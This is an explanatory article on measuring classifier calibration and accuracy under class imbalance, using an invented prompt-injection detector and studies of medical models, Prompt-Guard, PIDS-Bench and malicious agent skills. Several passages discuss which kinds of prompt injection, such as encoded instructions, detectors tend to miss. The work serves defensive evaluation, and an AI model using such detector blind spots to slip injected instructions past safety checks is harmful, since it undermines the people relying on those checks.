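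### Groceries that sold well were under-forecast

Grouping by outcome misleads even when the tester keeps all the cases. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, asks what an ideal forecast should have predicted, on average, for a grocery item that sold 1,234 times in a day. The right answer is usually lower than the 1,234 many people would give, because items with very high sales tend to be those that happened to sell better than expected.

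In a hypothetical shop, half the products sell an average of one unit a day and the other half sell five, with random variation from day to day (a Poisson distribution). The forecast for each product is exactly its true average, so products with a forecast of 5 sell 5 on average. But the products that sold 8 on a given day had an average forecast of 5.0, and those that sold none had an average forecast of 1.07. A manager who groups the products by sales would wrongly conclude that the forecast is too low for popular products and too high for unpopular ones.

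As Tichy points out, every product that sold nothing was over-forecast, because a forecast of average sales is above zero. Whether other sales were over- or under-forecast depends on what is normal for the seller. Ten luxury cars sold in a day by a small dealer were probably under-forecast, while ten bottles of orange juice sold by a supermarket were probably over-forecast. Grouping products by forecast and comparing each group's average sales with its forecast avoids this problem, and a reliability diagram works the same way.

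### What the attack-only figure does show

Grouping emails by outcome is still useful because it shows what share of attacks get low scores, which calibration doesn't measure. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read every email that scores below 0.01. With either version of the invented detector, 60% of attacks score that low and reach the agent. Recalibration makes the low score match the risk per email, but it doesn't reduce the number of attacks that get through.

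If attackers send ten times as many attacks of the same kinds, the miss rate also stays at 60%, but 5.7% of the passed inputs are then attacks, so the recalibrated score of 0.00605 becomes far too low. A security team that can't predict the base rate therefore has good reason to care about the miss rate.

The attack-only error combines detection and confidence in one average. An error of 0.6 could come from a detector that gives every attack a score of 0.4, or from one that gives 60% of attacks a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1. Lowering the threshold might let the first detector catch every attack with a tolerable number of false alarms, but the second could catch every attack only by flagging everything. Reporting the miss rate and false alarm rate at the thresholds in use distinguishes the two detectors.

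In Biswas's results, the larger Prompt-Guard model had an error of 0.907 on harmful indirect attacks, which means it gave them very low scores. That alone doesn't show the model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated detector that gave every input the base rate of 7.2% would have had an error of 0.928. The model's pooled ECE of 0.062 is better evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated detector's would be near 0.

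Class-conditional prediction sets also group cases by outcome, which is legitimate because their guarantee covers the error rate for each true class, not what a score means. In Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov's test on compounds that may cross the blood–brain barrier, the repair raised the accuracy of single-label predictions on the rarer class from 58.4% to 88.8%. Another method of building the sets, which made them slightly larger, covered 74.6% of the rarer class before the repair and 89.1% after.

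### Counting attacks within groups of scores

A tester can focus on the rare class and still group inputs by score. The simplest check is to compare the share of attacks among flagged inputs with the mean score of those inputs. For the original detector, the share is 44% and the mean score is 95%, so its alarms are overconfident. For the recalibrated detector, both are 44%.

For the inputs that the original detector passes, which include the missed attacks, the ratio of observed to expected attacks is more useful than the difference. Van Calster and colleagues define the *O:E ratio* as the number of events that occurred divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the model's scores. The ratio is 60 to about 20, or 3.0, for the passed inputs and 0.47 for the alarms. Over all 10,000 inputs it is 0.95, close to the ideal value of 1 only because the underestimate among the passed inputs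 and the overestimate among the alarms nearly cancel.

A cancer model shows a milder version of this. *Comprehensive epithelial tubo-ovarian cancer risk prediction model* reports 391 expected cancers and 374 observed, an O:E ratio of 0.96. But in the fifth of participants with the lowest predicted risk, about 1.5 cancers occurred for each one the model predicted. The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 1.1 to 1.9, but the underestimate matters because people in that group are the most likely to be told not to worry.

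This ratio does test calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines calibration separately at each score, so a tester can check it at just the low scores that users rely on. But a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the detector finds attacks. The recalibrated detector has a ratio of 1 in both groups and still misses 60 of the 100.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

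A single score can reflect both detection and calibration, and still emphasise harmful misses, if the tester weights decision thresholds. At a threshold *c*, the tester gives each false alarm a penalty of *c* and each miss a penalty of 1 − *c*, so at a threshold of 0.01 a miss is penalised 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. If an input has a probability *p* of being an attack, the expected penalty is *c*(1 − *p*) for flagging it and (1 − *c*)*p* for passing it. Flagging has the lower expected penalty exactly when *p* is above *c*, so confidence equal to *p* always leads to the decision with the lowest expected penalty. The heavier penalty for misses does not reward inflated confidence, because the threshold falls as that penalty rises.

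Averaging these costs over thresholds, with a weight *w*(*c*) for each, gives a proper score:

$$\int_0^1 w(c)\,\bigl[\,c\,P(\text{flagged, benign})+(1-c)\,P(\text{passed, rare})\,\bigr]\,dc$$

Zhu and colleagues explain that every proper score that assigns zero loss to a perfect prediction has this form. Equal weights give half the Brier score. Weights of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) give log loss, which is why log loss penalizes confident misses much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a disease where most patients would consider a miss about seven times as bad as a false alarm, they suggest a smooth weight that peaks at a threshold of 1/8.

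Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, weight all thresholds within a chosen range equally and ignore those outside it. (Their formula for the Brier score leaves out the factor of one half, which doesn't affect rankings.) In their example, doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive breast cancer drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of four models, the one trained with a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were counted, it had the best score, 0.00055 against 0.00066.

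The same calculation for the invented detector gives these total costs for 10,000 inputs, averaged over each range of thresholds:

| Detector | Thresholds 0.001 to 0.01 (a miss costs 99 to 999 false alarms) | Thresholds 0.005 to 0.05 (a miss costs 19 to 199 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| Recalibrated | 45.9 | 59.6 |
| Always answers 0.01 | 54.5 | 94.5 |
| Always answers 1 | 54.5 | 272 |

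When misses are extremely harmful, the original detector is slightly worse than flagging everything. At thresholds between 0.002 and 0.006, an operator who trusts its low score passes inputs that would be better to flag. Recalibration corrects this. In the second column, recalibration makes almost no difference because both versions lead to the same decisions at nearly every threshold. Both versions clearly outperform the detector that always outputs 0.01.

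The range of thresholds has to come from the operator's real costs, and a tester who picks it after seeing the results can probably make a favourite detector win. The costs also depend on the test set's base rate, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of log loss that averages over a range of base rates.

Weighting can't make up for a shortage of rare cases either. Lerch and colleagues found that scores weighted towards extremes ranked their simulated forecasters correctly where ordinary scores had not, but were often no better at detecting real differences between forecasts. When the test data contained no cases in the extreme region, the forecast that gave that region the lowest probability got the best weighted score. Likewise, on a test set without attacks, the detector that gave the lowest probabilities of attack would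 score best.

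## What does training on imbalanced data do to a network's confidence?

A network trained on 9,900 benign inputs and 100 attacks will usually give many new attacks low scores. These low scores are partly justified, because attacks are rare and a doubtful input is probably benign. But 100 examples may also be too few to learn what attacks look like, in which case some of the low scores are wrong. The usual remedies for class imbalance raise the justified scores too, so anyone who wants to use them should first find out why the scores are low.

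### How the class shares get into the scores

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy, on their training data. If a network can't tell the inputs in some group apart, it has to give them all the same score. When a share *p* of those inputs are attacks, the score that minimises log loss is *p*, because log loss is strictly proper. Training therefore pushes each score towards the share of attacks among similar training inputs. The invented detector separates its inputs into only two groups, for which these shares are 0.006 and 0.44.

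The class shares also determine the average score. The last layer of a network adds a constant, the bias, to every logit. The derivative of the total loss with respect to this constant is the sum of the differences *s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the scores add up to the number of attacks, and the mean training score equals the base rate.

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows how far a change in the base rate π moves each logit:

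$$\text{logit}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The first term is 0 at a base rate of 50% and −4.6 at 1%. A network trained on 1% attacks should therefore give every input a logit 4.6 lower than a network trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign cases would, even if both have learned equally well what attacks look like. This shift turns a score of 0.9 into 0.083, as in the earlier example.

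This accounts for most of the gap between the missed attacks' scores and 1 in the example. The original detector gives them 0.002, which is 0.998 below 1. A calibrated detector that couldn't tell them from nearby benign inputs would give them 0.006, which is still 0.994 below 1. Only the remaining 0.004 is miscalibration, though it makes the score a third of what it should be.

### What too few rare examples do

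A large network can often classify every training example correctly. After that, it can reduce the loss further only by making its logits more extreme, which moves its scores on the training examples towards 0 for one class and 1 for the other.

The 9,900 benign examples probably cover most kinds of benign input, so a new benign input usually resembles something in the training data. But a new attack may resemble none of the 100 training attacks. The network then classifies it as benign, like the training examples nearest to it, with the extreme confidence it acquired in training. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on imbalanced data often mistook rare cases for common ones but rarely did the reverse.

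The shortage does more harm the more the model has to learn from the rare cases. If it had to learn only the base rate, 100 attacks in 10,000 inputs would be enough, because the estimated log-odds would be too low by only about 0.005 on average, which is negligible compared with the shift of 4.6. But a network also has to learn what distinguishes attacks from benign inputs, often by fitting millions of weights.

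Two checks help to tell the causes apart. The first is AUROC. A lower base rate shifts all the logits equally and doesn't change their order, so a fall in AUROC after imbalanced training suggests a shortage of rare examples (or of benign ones, if the developer discarded many). The second is calibration on fresh data with the same base rate as the training data. A network that has only learned the base rate will be well calibrated on that data.

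### The warning of 2012

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data (and How to Fix Them)*, gave the first clear statement of the problem. They argued that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically give rare cases too low a probability, even when overall calibration looks good. To expose this, they split the Brier score by class:

$$\text{BS}^+=\frac{1}{n_{\text{rare}}}\sum_{\text{rare}}(1-s_i)^2,\qquad \text{BS}^-=\frac{1}{n_{\text{benign}}}\sum_{\text{benign}}s_i^2$$

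For the invented detector, this *stratified Brier score* is 0.60 for attacks and 0.005 for benign inputs. The pooled score of 0.0105 is the average of these two scores, weighted by class size.

Like the attack-only error, BS⁺ groups cases by outcome, so a high value shows that rare cases get low scores, but it doesn't show that the detector is miscalibrated. For example, recalibrating the invented detector worsens its BS⁺ from 0.60 to 0.72.

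Wallace and Dahabreh's remedy was to draw many balanced samples from the training data, train and calibrate a classifier on each, and average the results. Averaging recovers some of the information that each sample loses by leaving out benign cases. But each classifier learns a base rate of 50%, so the averaged scores will be too high wherever the rare class makes up less than half of the cases, unless someone corrects them for the real base rate.

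### Clinical classifiers before and after up-weighting

Lechuga López and colleagues tried to repair the low scores in their study of 25 conditions in intensive care. During training they gave extra weight to patients who had a condition, especially an uncommon one. The conditions affected between 6% and 45% of the 7,841 patients in the training data. These are the averages over all conditions for MedFuse:

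| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, patients with the condition | 49.2% | 8.4% |
| Calibration error, patients without it | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Pooled calibration error | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Pooled calibration error, adaptive bins | 2.9% | 20.3% |
| Pooled Brier score | 0.135 | 0.197 |
| AUROC | 0.739 | 0.742 |

The researchers interpret the first row as evidence that miscalibration was partly corrected. They add that the adaptive error and the Brier score both show error moving from patients with the condition to those without it. But the first two rows group patients by outcome, so those rows can't show that the original scores were wrong.

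The paper's other figures suggest that the original scores were about right. In a calibrated model, the Brier score equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of the scores. Combining this with the earlier identity for the mean score of true cases gives

$$1-\mathbb{E}[S\mid Y=1]=\frac{\text{Brier}}{\pi}$$

The published Brier scores are split by class, so they also show the base rate of each condition in the test data. Calibrated models with the same Brier scores would give patients who have the condition an average probability 67 percentage points below 100%. MedFuse's average for these patients was 66 points below, as measured by the adaptive version of the error. The 49.2% in the table is lower because its bins can contain both missed and detected patients, whose errors partly cancel. The original model gave sick patients low scores because many of the conditions were uncommon and hard to recognise.

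After the up-weighting, the predicted risks were much too high. The adaptive bins group patients by score, so the rise from 2.9% to 20.3% is a real loss of calibration. About 5% of the test patients had "other upper respiratory disease", and the published errors imply that their average predicted risk rose from about 6% to 37%.

The ordinary pooled error barely reflected this because it groups patients by confidence. When every predicted risk is too high, the "no" predictions are underconfident and the "yes" predictions are overconfident, and these errors can cancel within a group.

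### Foundation models for tables

McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a network pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. A user supplies labelled rows as context, and the network classifies new rows without changing its weights. They varied the share of rare cases in the context from 5% to 50%, using 11 datasets and contexts of 100, 500 or 1,000 rows. Every test set had 500 cases of each class.

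With balanced context, the network was well calibrated. As the rare class's share of the context shrank, the scores fell further below the observed frequencies, which the researchers call a bias towards the majority class. They grouped cases by score, so the mismatch is real, but they measured it on a balanced test set. A network that correctly learned a base rate of 5% from its context would show the same pattern. On the balanced test set, 50% of the cases it scored 0.05 should belong to the rare class, as should 95% of those it scored 0.5.

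The best thresholds support this explanation. If the network has only learned the base rate, an input whose score equals that rate is equally typical of both classes, so average accuracy over the two classes should be highest when the threshold equals the base rate. On a dataset of chess endgames with 500 context rows, the best threshold stayed close to the rare class's share when that share was 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

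A shortage of rare examples also did harm when the context was tiny. With 25 rows from the chess data, the AUROC was much lower when the rare class made up 10% of the rows (two or three examples) than when it made up 50%. A changed base rate can't explain the drop. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the network missed about 80% of the rare cases.

### Estimating performance without labels

A hospital that applies a classifier to new scans often has no correct diagnoses to check the predictions against. If the classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so the hospital can estimate accuracy from the confidences alone. This estimate is fairly close for the invented detector, which has an average confidence of 99.8% and an accuracy of 98.9%.

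The same scores greatly overestimate recall. They add up to 85.5 expected attacks among the flagged inputs and 19.8 among the passed ones, which suggests that the detector catches 81% of attacks, but it actually catches 40%.

Li and colleagues argue that methods that adjust all confidences in the same way, such as temperature scaling, leave models underconfident about minority classes and overconfident about majority ones. Their tool, MOVAL, fits separate parameters for each class on labelled data so that estimated metrics, such as accuracy and recall, match the real ones. It then uses those parameters to estimate performance on unlabelled data. They tested it on six tasks in 6,572 settings. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, where a model labels each pixel.

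These results compare estimated performance with real performance for whole datasets or classes. They are good evidence that confidence errors differ too much between classes for one shared adjustment to correct. They don't establish that a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance, because scores that are too high and too low can cancel out within a class. Testers should judge underconfidence about a minority class on the cases the model assigns to that class, not on the class's true members.

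Separate temperatures also cannot fully correct alarm scores when most alarms are false. Dividing a positive logit by any temperature leaves it positive, which keeps the score above 0.5, so no temperature can lower the invented detector's alarm score from 0.95 to the correct 0.44.

### What the usual remedies do to the scores

*Undersampling* discards benign training cases until the classes are equal in size. *Oversampling* repeats the rare cases, and a variant called SMOTE creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. *Class weights* multiply the loss on each rare case by a constant. With 99 benign inputs for every attack, balancing the classes by any of these methods multiplies the influence of an attack, relative to a benign input, by 99. As in the forecaster's dilemma, the score that minimises the loss then corresponds to 99 times the true odds of an attack.

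*Logit adjustment* achieves the same result without changing the data. The developer adds the logarithm of the base-rate odds, here −4.6, to each logit during training and leaves it out afterwards. The network's own logits then only have to represent the likelihood ratio. An operator who wants probabilities for the original base rate can add the constant back.

*Focal loss* multiplies the log loss of each case by (1 − *q*)^γ, where *q* is the probability the network gives the true class and γ is usually 2. If the network gives a benign input a 0.002 probability of being an attack, that input keeps only 0.0004% of its normal loss, while an attack given the same probability keeps 99.6%. Training therefore concentrates on difficult cases of either class instead of the thousands of easy benign ones.

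Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, because its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is closer to 0.5 than the true probability. With γ = 2, an input that has a 1% chance of being an attack gets the lowest expected loss at a score of 0.15. This shift towards 0.5 can offset the overconfidence of an overfitted network, but it makes low scores much too high in a network that fits well.

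If training reached the lowest possible loss, the invented detector's two groups of inputs would get these scores:

| Training method | Score of the 9,910 passed inputs | Score of the 90 flagged inputs | Pooled ECE | Attack-only error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Balanced resampling, class weights or logit adjustment | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

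All three versions have an AUROC of 0.70 and flag the same 90 inputs at a threshold of 0.4. The balancing methods more than halve the attack-only error but catch no additional attacks at that threshold.

Real training departs from this ideal. A network that fits every training example perfectly can bring both the weighted and the unweighted loss close to 0, so class weights may change its scores very little. Repeated examples are also easy to memorise. McDowell and colleagues found that oversampling made TabPFN worse than doing nothing, and they blame the network for fitting the repeated rows too closely. These are their averages over all datasets and the imbalanced contexts, at a threshold of 0.5 except where the method moves it:

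| Method | Average accuracy of the two classes | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Threshold moved to the rare share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Undersampling | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Artificial rare cases | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| Oversampling | 62.1% | 25.9% |

TabPFN doesn't train on the user's data, so class weights could not be tested. Moving the threshold, which leaves every score unchanged, did at least as well on average accuracy as any method that changed the context.

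### Balancing the data damaged risk estimates

The most systematic test of resampling comes from medical statistics. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated patients with 8 or 16 measurements each, at base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, with training sets from half to twice the recommended minimum size. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of the 18 scenarios.

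They trained six kinds of model on every dataset, once without correction and once after each of four resampling methods. The models, none of them neural networks, were logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and two ensembles that balance their data internally.

At a base rate of 20%, the four ordinary models were well calibrated without any correction. Every correction made them overestimate risk, except oversampling with the random forest. The two self-balancing ensembles also overestimated it. A calibration intercept is the constant that must be added to a model's logits to make its average predicted risk correct. The ensembles' median intercepts were −1.27 and −1.30. Learning a base rate of 50% instead of 20% should produce an intercept of about −1.39, so the wrong base rate accounts for nearly all of the error.

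At a base rate of 2%, with 8 measurements and the recommended 1,797 training patients, the medians were as follows. Each cell gives the result without correction, with undersampling and with oversampling:

| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.02 / 0.19 / 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 / 0.84 / 0.80 | 1.41 / 0.96 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.17 / 0.05 |
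| Random forest | 0.78 / 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 1.18 / 0.53 | 0.02 / 0.18 / 0.02 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 / 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.52 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.21 / 0.02 |

The *calibration slope* is 1 when the logits are spread out correctly and below 1 when the scores are too extreme. The uncorrected Brier scores of 0.02 aren't impressive in themselves, because a model that always predicts a risk of 0 would score the same. But undersampling made the Brier score eight to ten times worse.

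Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model by adding a constant to its logits. This brought logistic regression's Brier score back to 0.02 after every imbalance correction, as expected if the wrong base rate had caused most of the damage. The slopes didn't change. XGBoost with oversampling still had a slope of 0.25, probably because it had overfitted the repeated cases. Undersampling has the opposite weakness, since it discards all but about 72 of the 1,797 patients to match the roughly 36 rare cases.

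Real data gave a similar result. The researchers predicted death within 90 days of admission to intensive care, training on 976 patients, of whom 166 died, and testing on 33,122 others. Every model with a correction overestimated the risk, this time including the random forest with oversampling.

Training without correcting the imbalance doesn't guarantee good calibration either. At a base rate of 2%, the reliability curves of the uncorrected models varied widely between simulated datasets. The study does not directly cover networks with thousands of inputs, although any model that minimises log loss on balanced data will learn the balanced base rate.

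### When the corrections are worth having

Some users need only the order of the scores, not probabilities. A laboratory that tests the 50 highest-ranked molecules is one example, and training on balanced data can improve its ranking. In the simulation at a base rate of 2%, undersampling raised the support vector machine's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 and the random forest's from 0.78 to 0.82. After recalibration, both were sometimes slightly better calibrated than their uncorrected versions. Logistic regression and XGBoost ranked patients slightly worse after undersampling, so developers have to test it on their own model. Logistic regression without any correction had an AUROC of 0.84, the same as the support vector machine after undersampling.

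Higher recall is a weaker reason to undersample, because lowering the threshold also raises recall, without retraining. Undersampling does save computation. TabPFN's computation grows with the square of the number of context rows, so cutting 1,000 rows with 5% rare cases to a balanced 100 reduces it to about a hundredth. In McDowell and colleagues' tests, undersampling lowered average accuracy only slightly.

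Up-weighting may also help when a model refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor. Lechuga López and colleagues measured AUROC on the remaining cases as the referral rate increased. The average across all referral rates rose from 0.705 to 0.764 after up-weighting, although the ordinary AUROC hardly changed. They caution that the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

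This is probably because their models treated risks near 50% as the most uncertain. If a condition affects 5% of patients, hardly anyone has a risk above 50%, so the patients closest to 50% are the most likely to be ill. The original model refers them first and keeps the patients it gives a low risk, including the sick ones it has missed. Up-weighting moves the borderline patients closer to 50%. Measuring uncertainty by distance from a lower risk, such as the base rate, would probably have a similar effect without changing the risk estimates.

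## What does a balanced test set correct, and what does it distort?

Balancing the test data changes only how much each case counts, whereas balancing the training data changes the detector's scores. Testers balance the test data so that thousands of easy benign inputs don't hide the missed attacks. This works well for measuring accuracy, but the calibration results apply to a population in which half of all inputs are attacks, and few detectors work under those conditions.

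### Two ways to weight the classes equally

The simplest way to balance the 10,000-input example is to keep all 100 attacks and a random 100 of the 9,900 benign inputs. The alternative is to keep every input but count each attack as 50 cases and each benign input as 0.505, so each class totals 5,000.

*Balanced accuracy* is accuracy with equal class weights, or the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs passed:

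$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\text{miss rate})+(1-\text{false alarm rate})\bigr]$$

The invented detector has a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.995)/2, or about 0.70. A detector that labels everything benign has higher ordinary accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, note that balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of Youden's J, the share of rare cases caught minus the false alarm rate. Youden's J is the same as Peirce's measure, so Finley's score of 0.52 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.76.

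Discarding and reweighting estimate the same quantity, because a random sample of the benign inputs contains, on average, the same share of false alarms as the full set, but a small sample can be far off. Only 50 of the 9,900 benign inputs set off the invented detector. In about 60% of random draws, the 100 inputs kept include none of these, so the false alarm rate appears to be 0. In the remaining draws it appears to be at least 1%, which is twice the true rate. Reweighting uses all 9,900 inputs and gives 0.5%. Discarding adds little uncertainty to balanced accuracy, where most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 attacks, but it makes any forecast of precision much less reliable. Collot and colleagues also object that discarding wastes expensive labels.

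*Balanced ECE* applies the same weights to calibration error. If bin *k* holds a share *a*ₖ of all the attacks and a share *b*ₖ of all the benign inputs, then

$$\text{balanced ECE}=\sum_k\frac{a_k+b_k}{2}\,\left|\,\bar s_k-\frac{a_k}{a_k+b_k}\right|$$

where *s̄*ₖ is the weighted mean score in the bin. Weights can also undo a balance that already exists. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) tests probability estimates on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then weights the cases to restore each dataset's original mix. In a dataset where 4.87% of people had a stroke, each stroke case counts as about 0.1 and every other case as about 1.9.

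### The example with equal weights

The low-scoring group contains 60% of the attacks and 99.5% of the benign inputs, so with equal weights attacks make up 37.6% of it. They make up 98.8% of the alarms. The detector's scores for the two groups are 0.002 and 0.95, which gives

$$\text{balanced ECE}=0.797\times|0.002-0.376|+0.203\times|0.95-0.988|=0.298+0.008=0.306$$

The ordinary ECE was 0.0086. The missed attacks now dominate the result, as the tester wanted.

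The weighting also makes the alarms look slightly underconfident, when in use they are overconfident. Each alarm is scored at 0.95, a 95% chance of an attack. On the balanced data 98.8% of the alarms are correct, but in use only 44% are. A developer who relied on the balanced reliability diagram would raise the score to 0.988, when it should be lowered to about 0.44.

The version recalibrated to the natural base rate makes the conflict plainer. Its ordinary ECE is 0, but its balanced ECE is 0.405:

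| Detector | ECE at 1% attacks | Balanced ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.002 and 0.95) | 0.0086 | 0.306 |
| Recalibrated at 1% attacks (0.006 and 0.444) | 0 | 0.405 |
| Recalibrated on balanced data (0.376 and 0.988) | 0.372 | 0 |
| Always answers 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.49 | 0 |

No set of scores for these two groups can be right in both columns. Equal weights multiply the odds of an attack in every bin by 99, so a score that was correct before is too low afterwards. The only detector that stays calibrated is one that gives every attack a score of 1 and every benign input a score of 0. (Multiplying each score's odds by the same 99 would suit the scores to the balanced set, but then they would be wrong in use.)

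The balanced ECE is similar enough to the attack-only error to share its main defect. When every bin contains a larger share of attacks than its scores imply, as here, the balanced ECE equals half the difference between the attack-only error and the mean benign score. That is (0.619 − 0.007)/2 ≈ 0.31 for the original detector and (0.819 − 0.008)/2 ≈ 0.41 for the recalibrated one. Recalibration makes both measures worse because it lowers the attacks' scores.

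Balanced ECE does help compare the larger Prompt-Guard model's results on direct and indirect attacks in Biswas's tests. The model's pooled ECE was 0.302 on direct attacks and 0.062 on harmful indirect ones, mostly because the second test contained fewer attacks. With attacks and benign cases weighted equally, the figures would be roughly 0.38 and 0.45, which is consistent with the lower scores the model gave indirect attacks. A tester who wants only this information can get it more directly from the attack scores.

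### The same detectors on different mixtures

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, tested four intrusion detectors on two mixtures of the same traffic without retraining them or moving their thresholds. The traffic came from a laboratory network of 105 internet-connected devices. After Tolay removed duplicates, the main test set held 163,513 benign records and 2,926,586 attack records. Tolay calls this mixture natural, but its 94.7% share of attacks reflects how the laboratory generated the data, with floods of attack traffic, and says little about ordinary networks. The balanced set contained all the benign records and an equal number of attacks. The weakest detector, a logistic regression, had these results:

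| Measure | 94.7% attacks | 50% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.822 | 0.761 |
| F1, attacks positive | 0.898 | 0.776 |
| AUPRC | 0.987 | 0.841 |
| AUROC | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Share of attacks caught | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| False alarm rate | 0.308 | 0.308 |

The detector flags almost a third of benign traffic on both sets, which an AUPRC of 0.987 does not show. The results also confirm that discarding attacks and reweighting the classes give nearly the same balanced accuracy. It is 0.760 when the two class rates are averaged on the full set, and 0.761 on the balanced set, which leaves out 2.76 million attacks.

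Balancing can also raise accuracy. XGBoost missed 2.8% of attacks but flagged only 0.5% of benign records, so its accuracy rose from 0.973 to 0.984 when balancing gave the benign records more weight.

The mixture can also lead a developer to choose a bad threshold. When Tolay chose the logistic regression's threshold by maximising F1 on attack-heavy validation data, the threshold fell from 0.50 to 0.11. The detector then flagged 69% of benign traffic, yet its accuracy on the attack-heavy test rose to 0.887 and its F1 to 0.939. On the balanced set, accuracy fell to 0.616 and F1 to 0.705, so the balanced set would have exposed the mistake.

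Collections of attacks on AI agents can have the same problem. *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign "skills", packages of instructions and code that an agent can install. On skills from sources not seen in training, the paper's strongest text classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. Its balanced accuracy on those skills is 0.67, but the same two rates would give an F1 of 0.89 at the collection's overall mix of malicious and benign skills.

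In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image classification tasks. They compared results on a balanced test set with those on mixtures in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on the balanced set did not transfer to the imbalanced mixtures. Accuracy differed from its balanced value by up to 0.41, F1 by up to 0.46 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) by up to 0.32, while balanced accuracy and AUROC stayed stable. That stability is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers drew every mixture for a task from the same pool of images. A new hospital may also have different kinds of patients, which can change the error rates within each class.

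*On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (Illes, 2022), an older study of Windows malware, seems at first to contradict this stability. Balanced tests were long the norm in that field. Illes cites a survey of 40 papers in which just 5 used at least ten benign files for each malicious one, and 36 reported only accuracy. Illes trained detectors on 204,800 files, half of them malicious, and tested them on 1,500 malicious files with 1 to 128 times as many benign ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of malware that some detectors caught dropped sharply as the number of benign files per malicious file rose from one to eight, then stayed flat. Illes concluded that a test needs at least eight benign files for each malicious one.

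The ratio by itself can't cause such a drop, because both rates are calculated within a single class. At 1:1, though, a 1% false alarm rate corresponds to just 15 benign files, so the threshold is unreliable. The larger sets may also have contained different kinds of benign file. Some detectors never reached a false alarm rate as low as 1%, which makes their results harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues, whom Illes cites, found roughly constant rates from 1:1 to 1:100 in an earlier Android study. The number and variety of benign files are therefore a better explanation than the ratio.

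Illes found that some gradient-boosted models had an accuracy above 85% on balanced data, yet in some runs they caught less than half the malware when the threshold was set for a 1% false alarm rate. An accuracy of 85% can come from many misses and few false alarms, or the reverse, so it doesn't show how much malware a model will miss at a given false alarm rate.

### Balancing the kinds of attack

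Equal class weights don't change the mix of attacks within the rare class. Suppose 90 of the 100 attacks in the example are plain instructions and 10 are encoded text, and the detector catches 40 of the plain ones and none of the encoded ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.70. Giving each kind of attack equal weight would lower the measured detection rate from 40% to 22% and draw attention to the encoded attacks.

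Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, built a test set on this principle for prompt-injection detectors. They sorted the injections in their full collection into six types. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions make up 29% of the injections, and encoded instructions, the least common type, 9%. For the balanced set, they aimed for 200 injections of each type and 1,200 benign prompts. After they removed duplicates, fewer than 200 injections remained for both encoded instructions and attacks hidden in tool calls, so the set has 1,097 injections rather than 1,200.

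Of the two neural detectors that Shire and Kim trained, one caught between 95.8% and 100% of each attack type and the other between 96.0% and 100%. Both did worst on direct orders, the most common type. The results are less reassuring for the two scarce types, because the researchers had to supplement them with paraphrases written by a language model, which vary less in wording than real attacks.

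The serious errors were on benign prompts. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test set, where 53% of the prompts were attacks, and it flagged only 1.2% of the benign ones. When they gave it harmless prompts about security and related topics, it flagged 31% of those from public collections and 48% of those written for the test. The main test set was already nearly balanced, so reweighting the classes could not have revealed these false positives.

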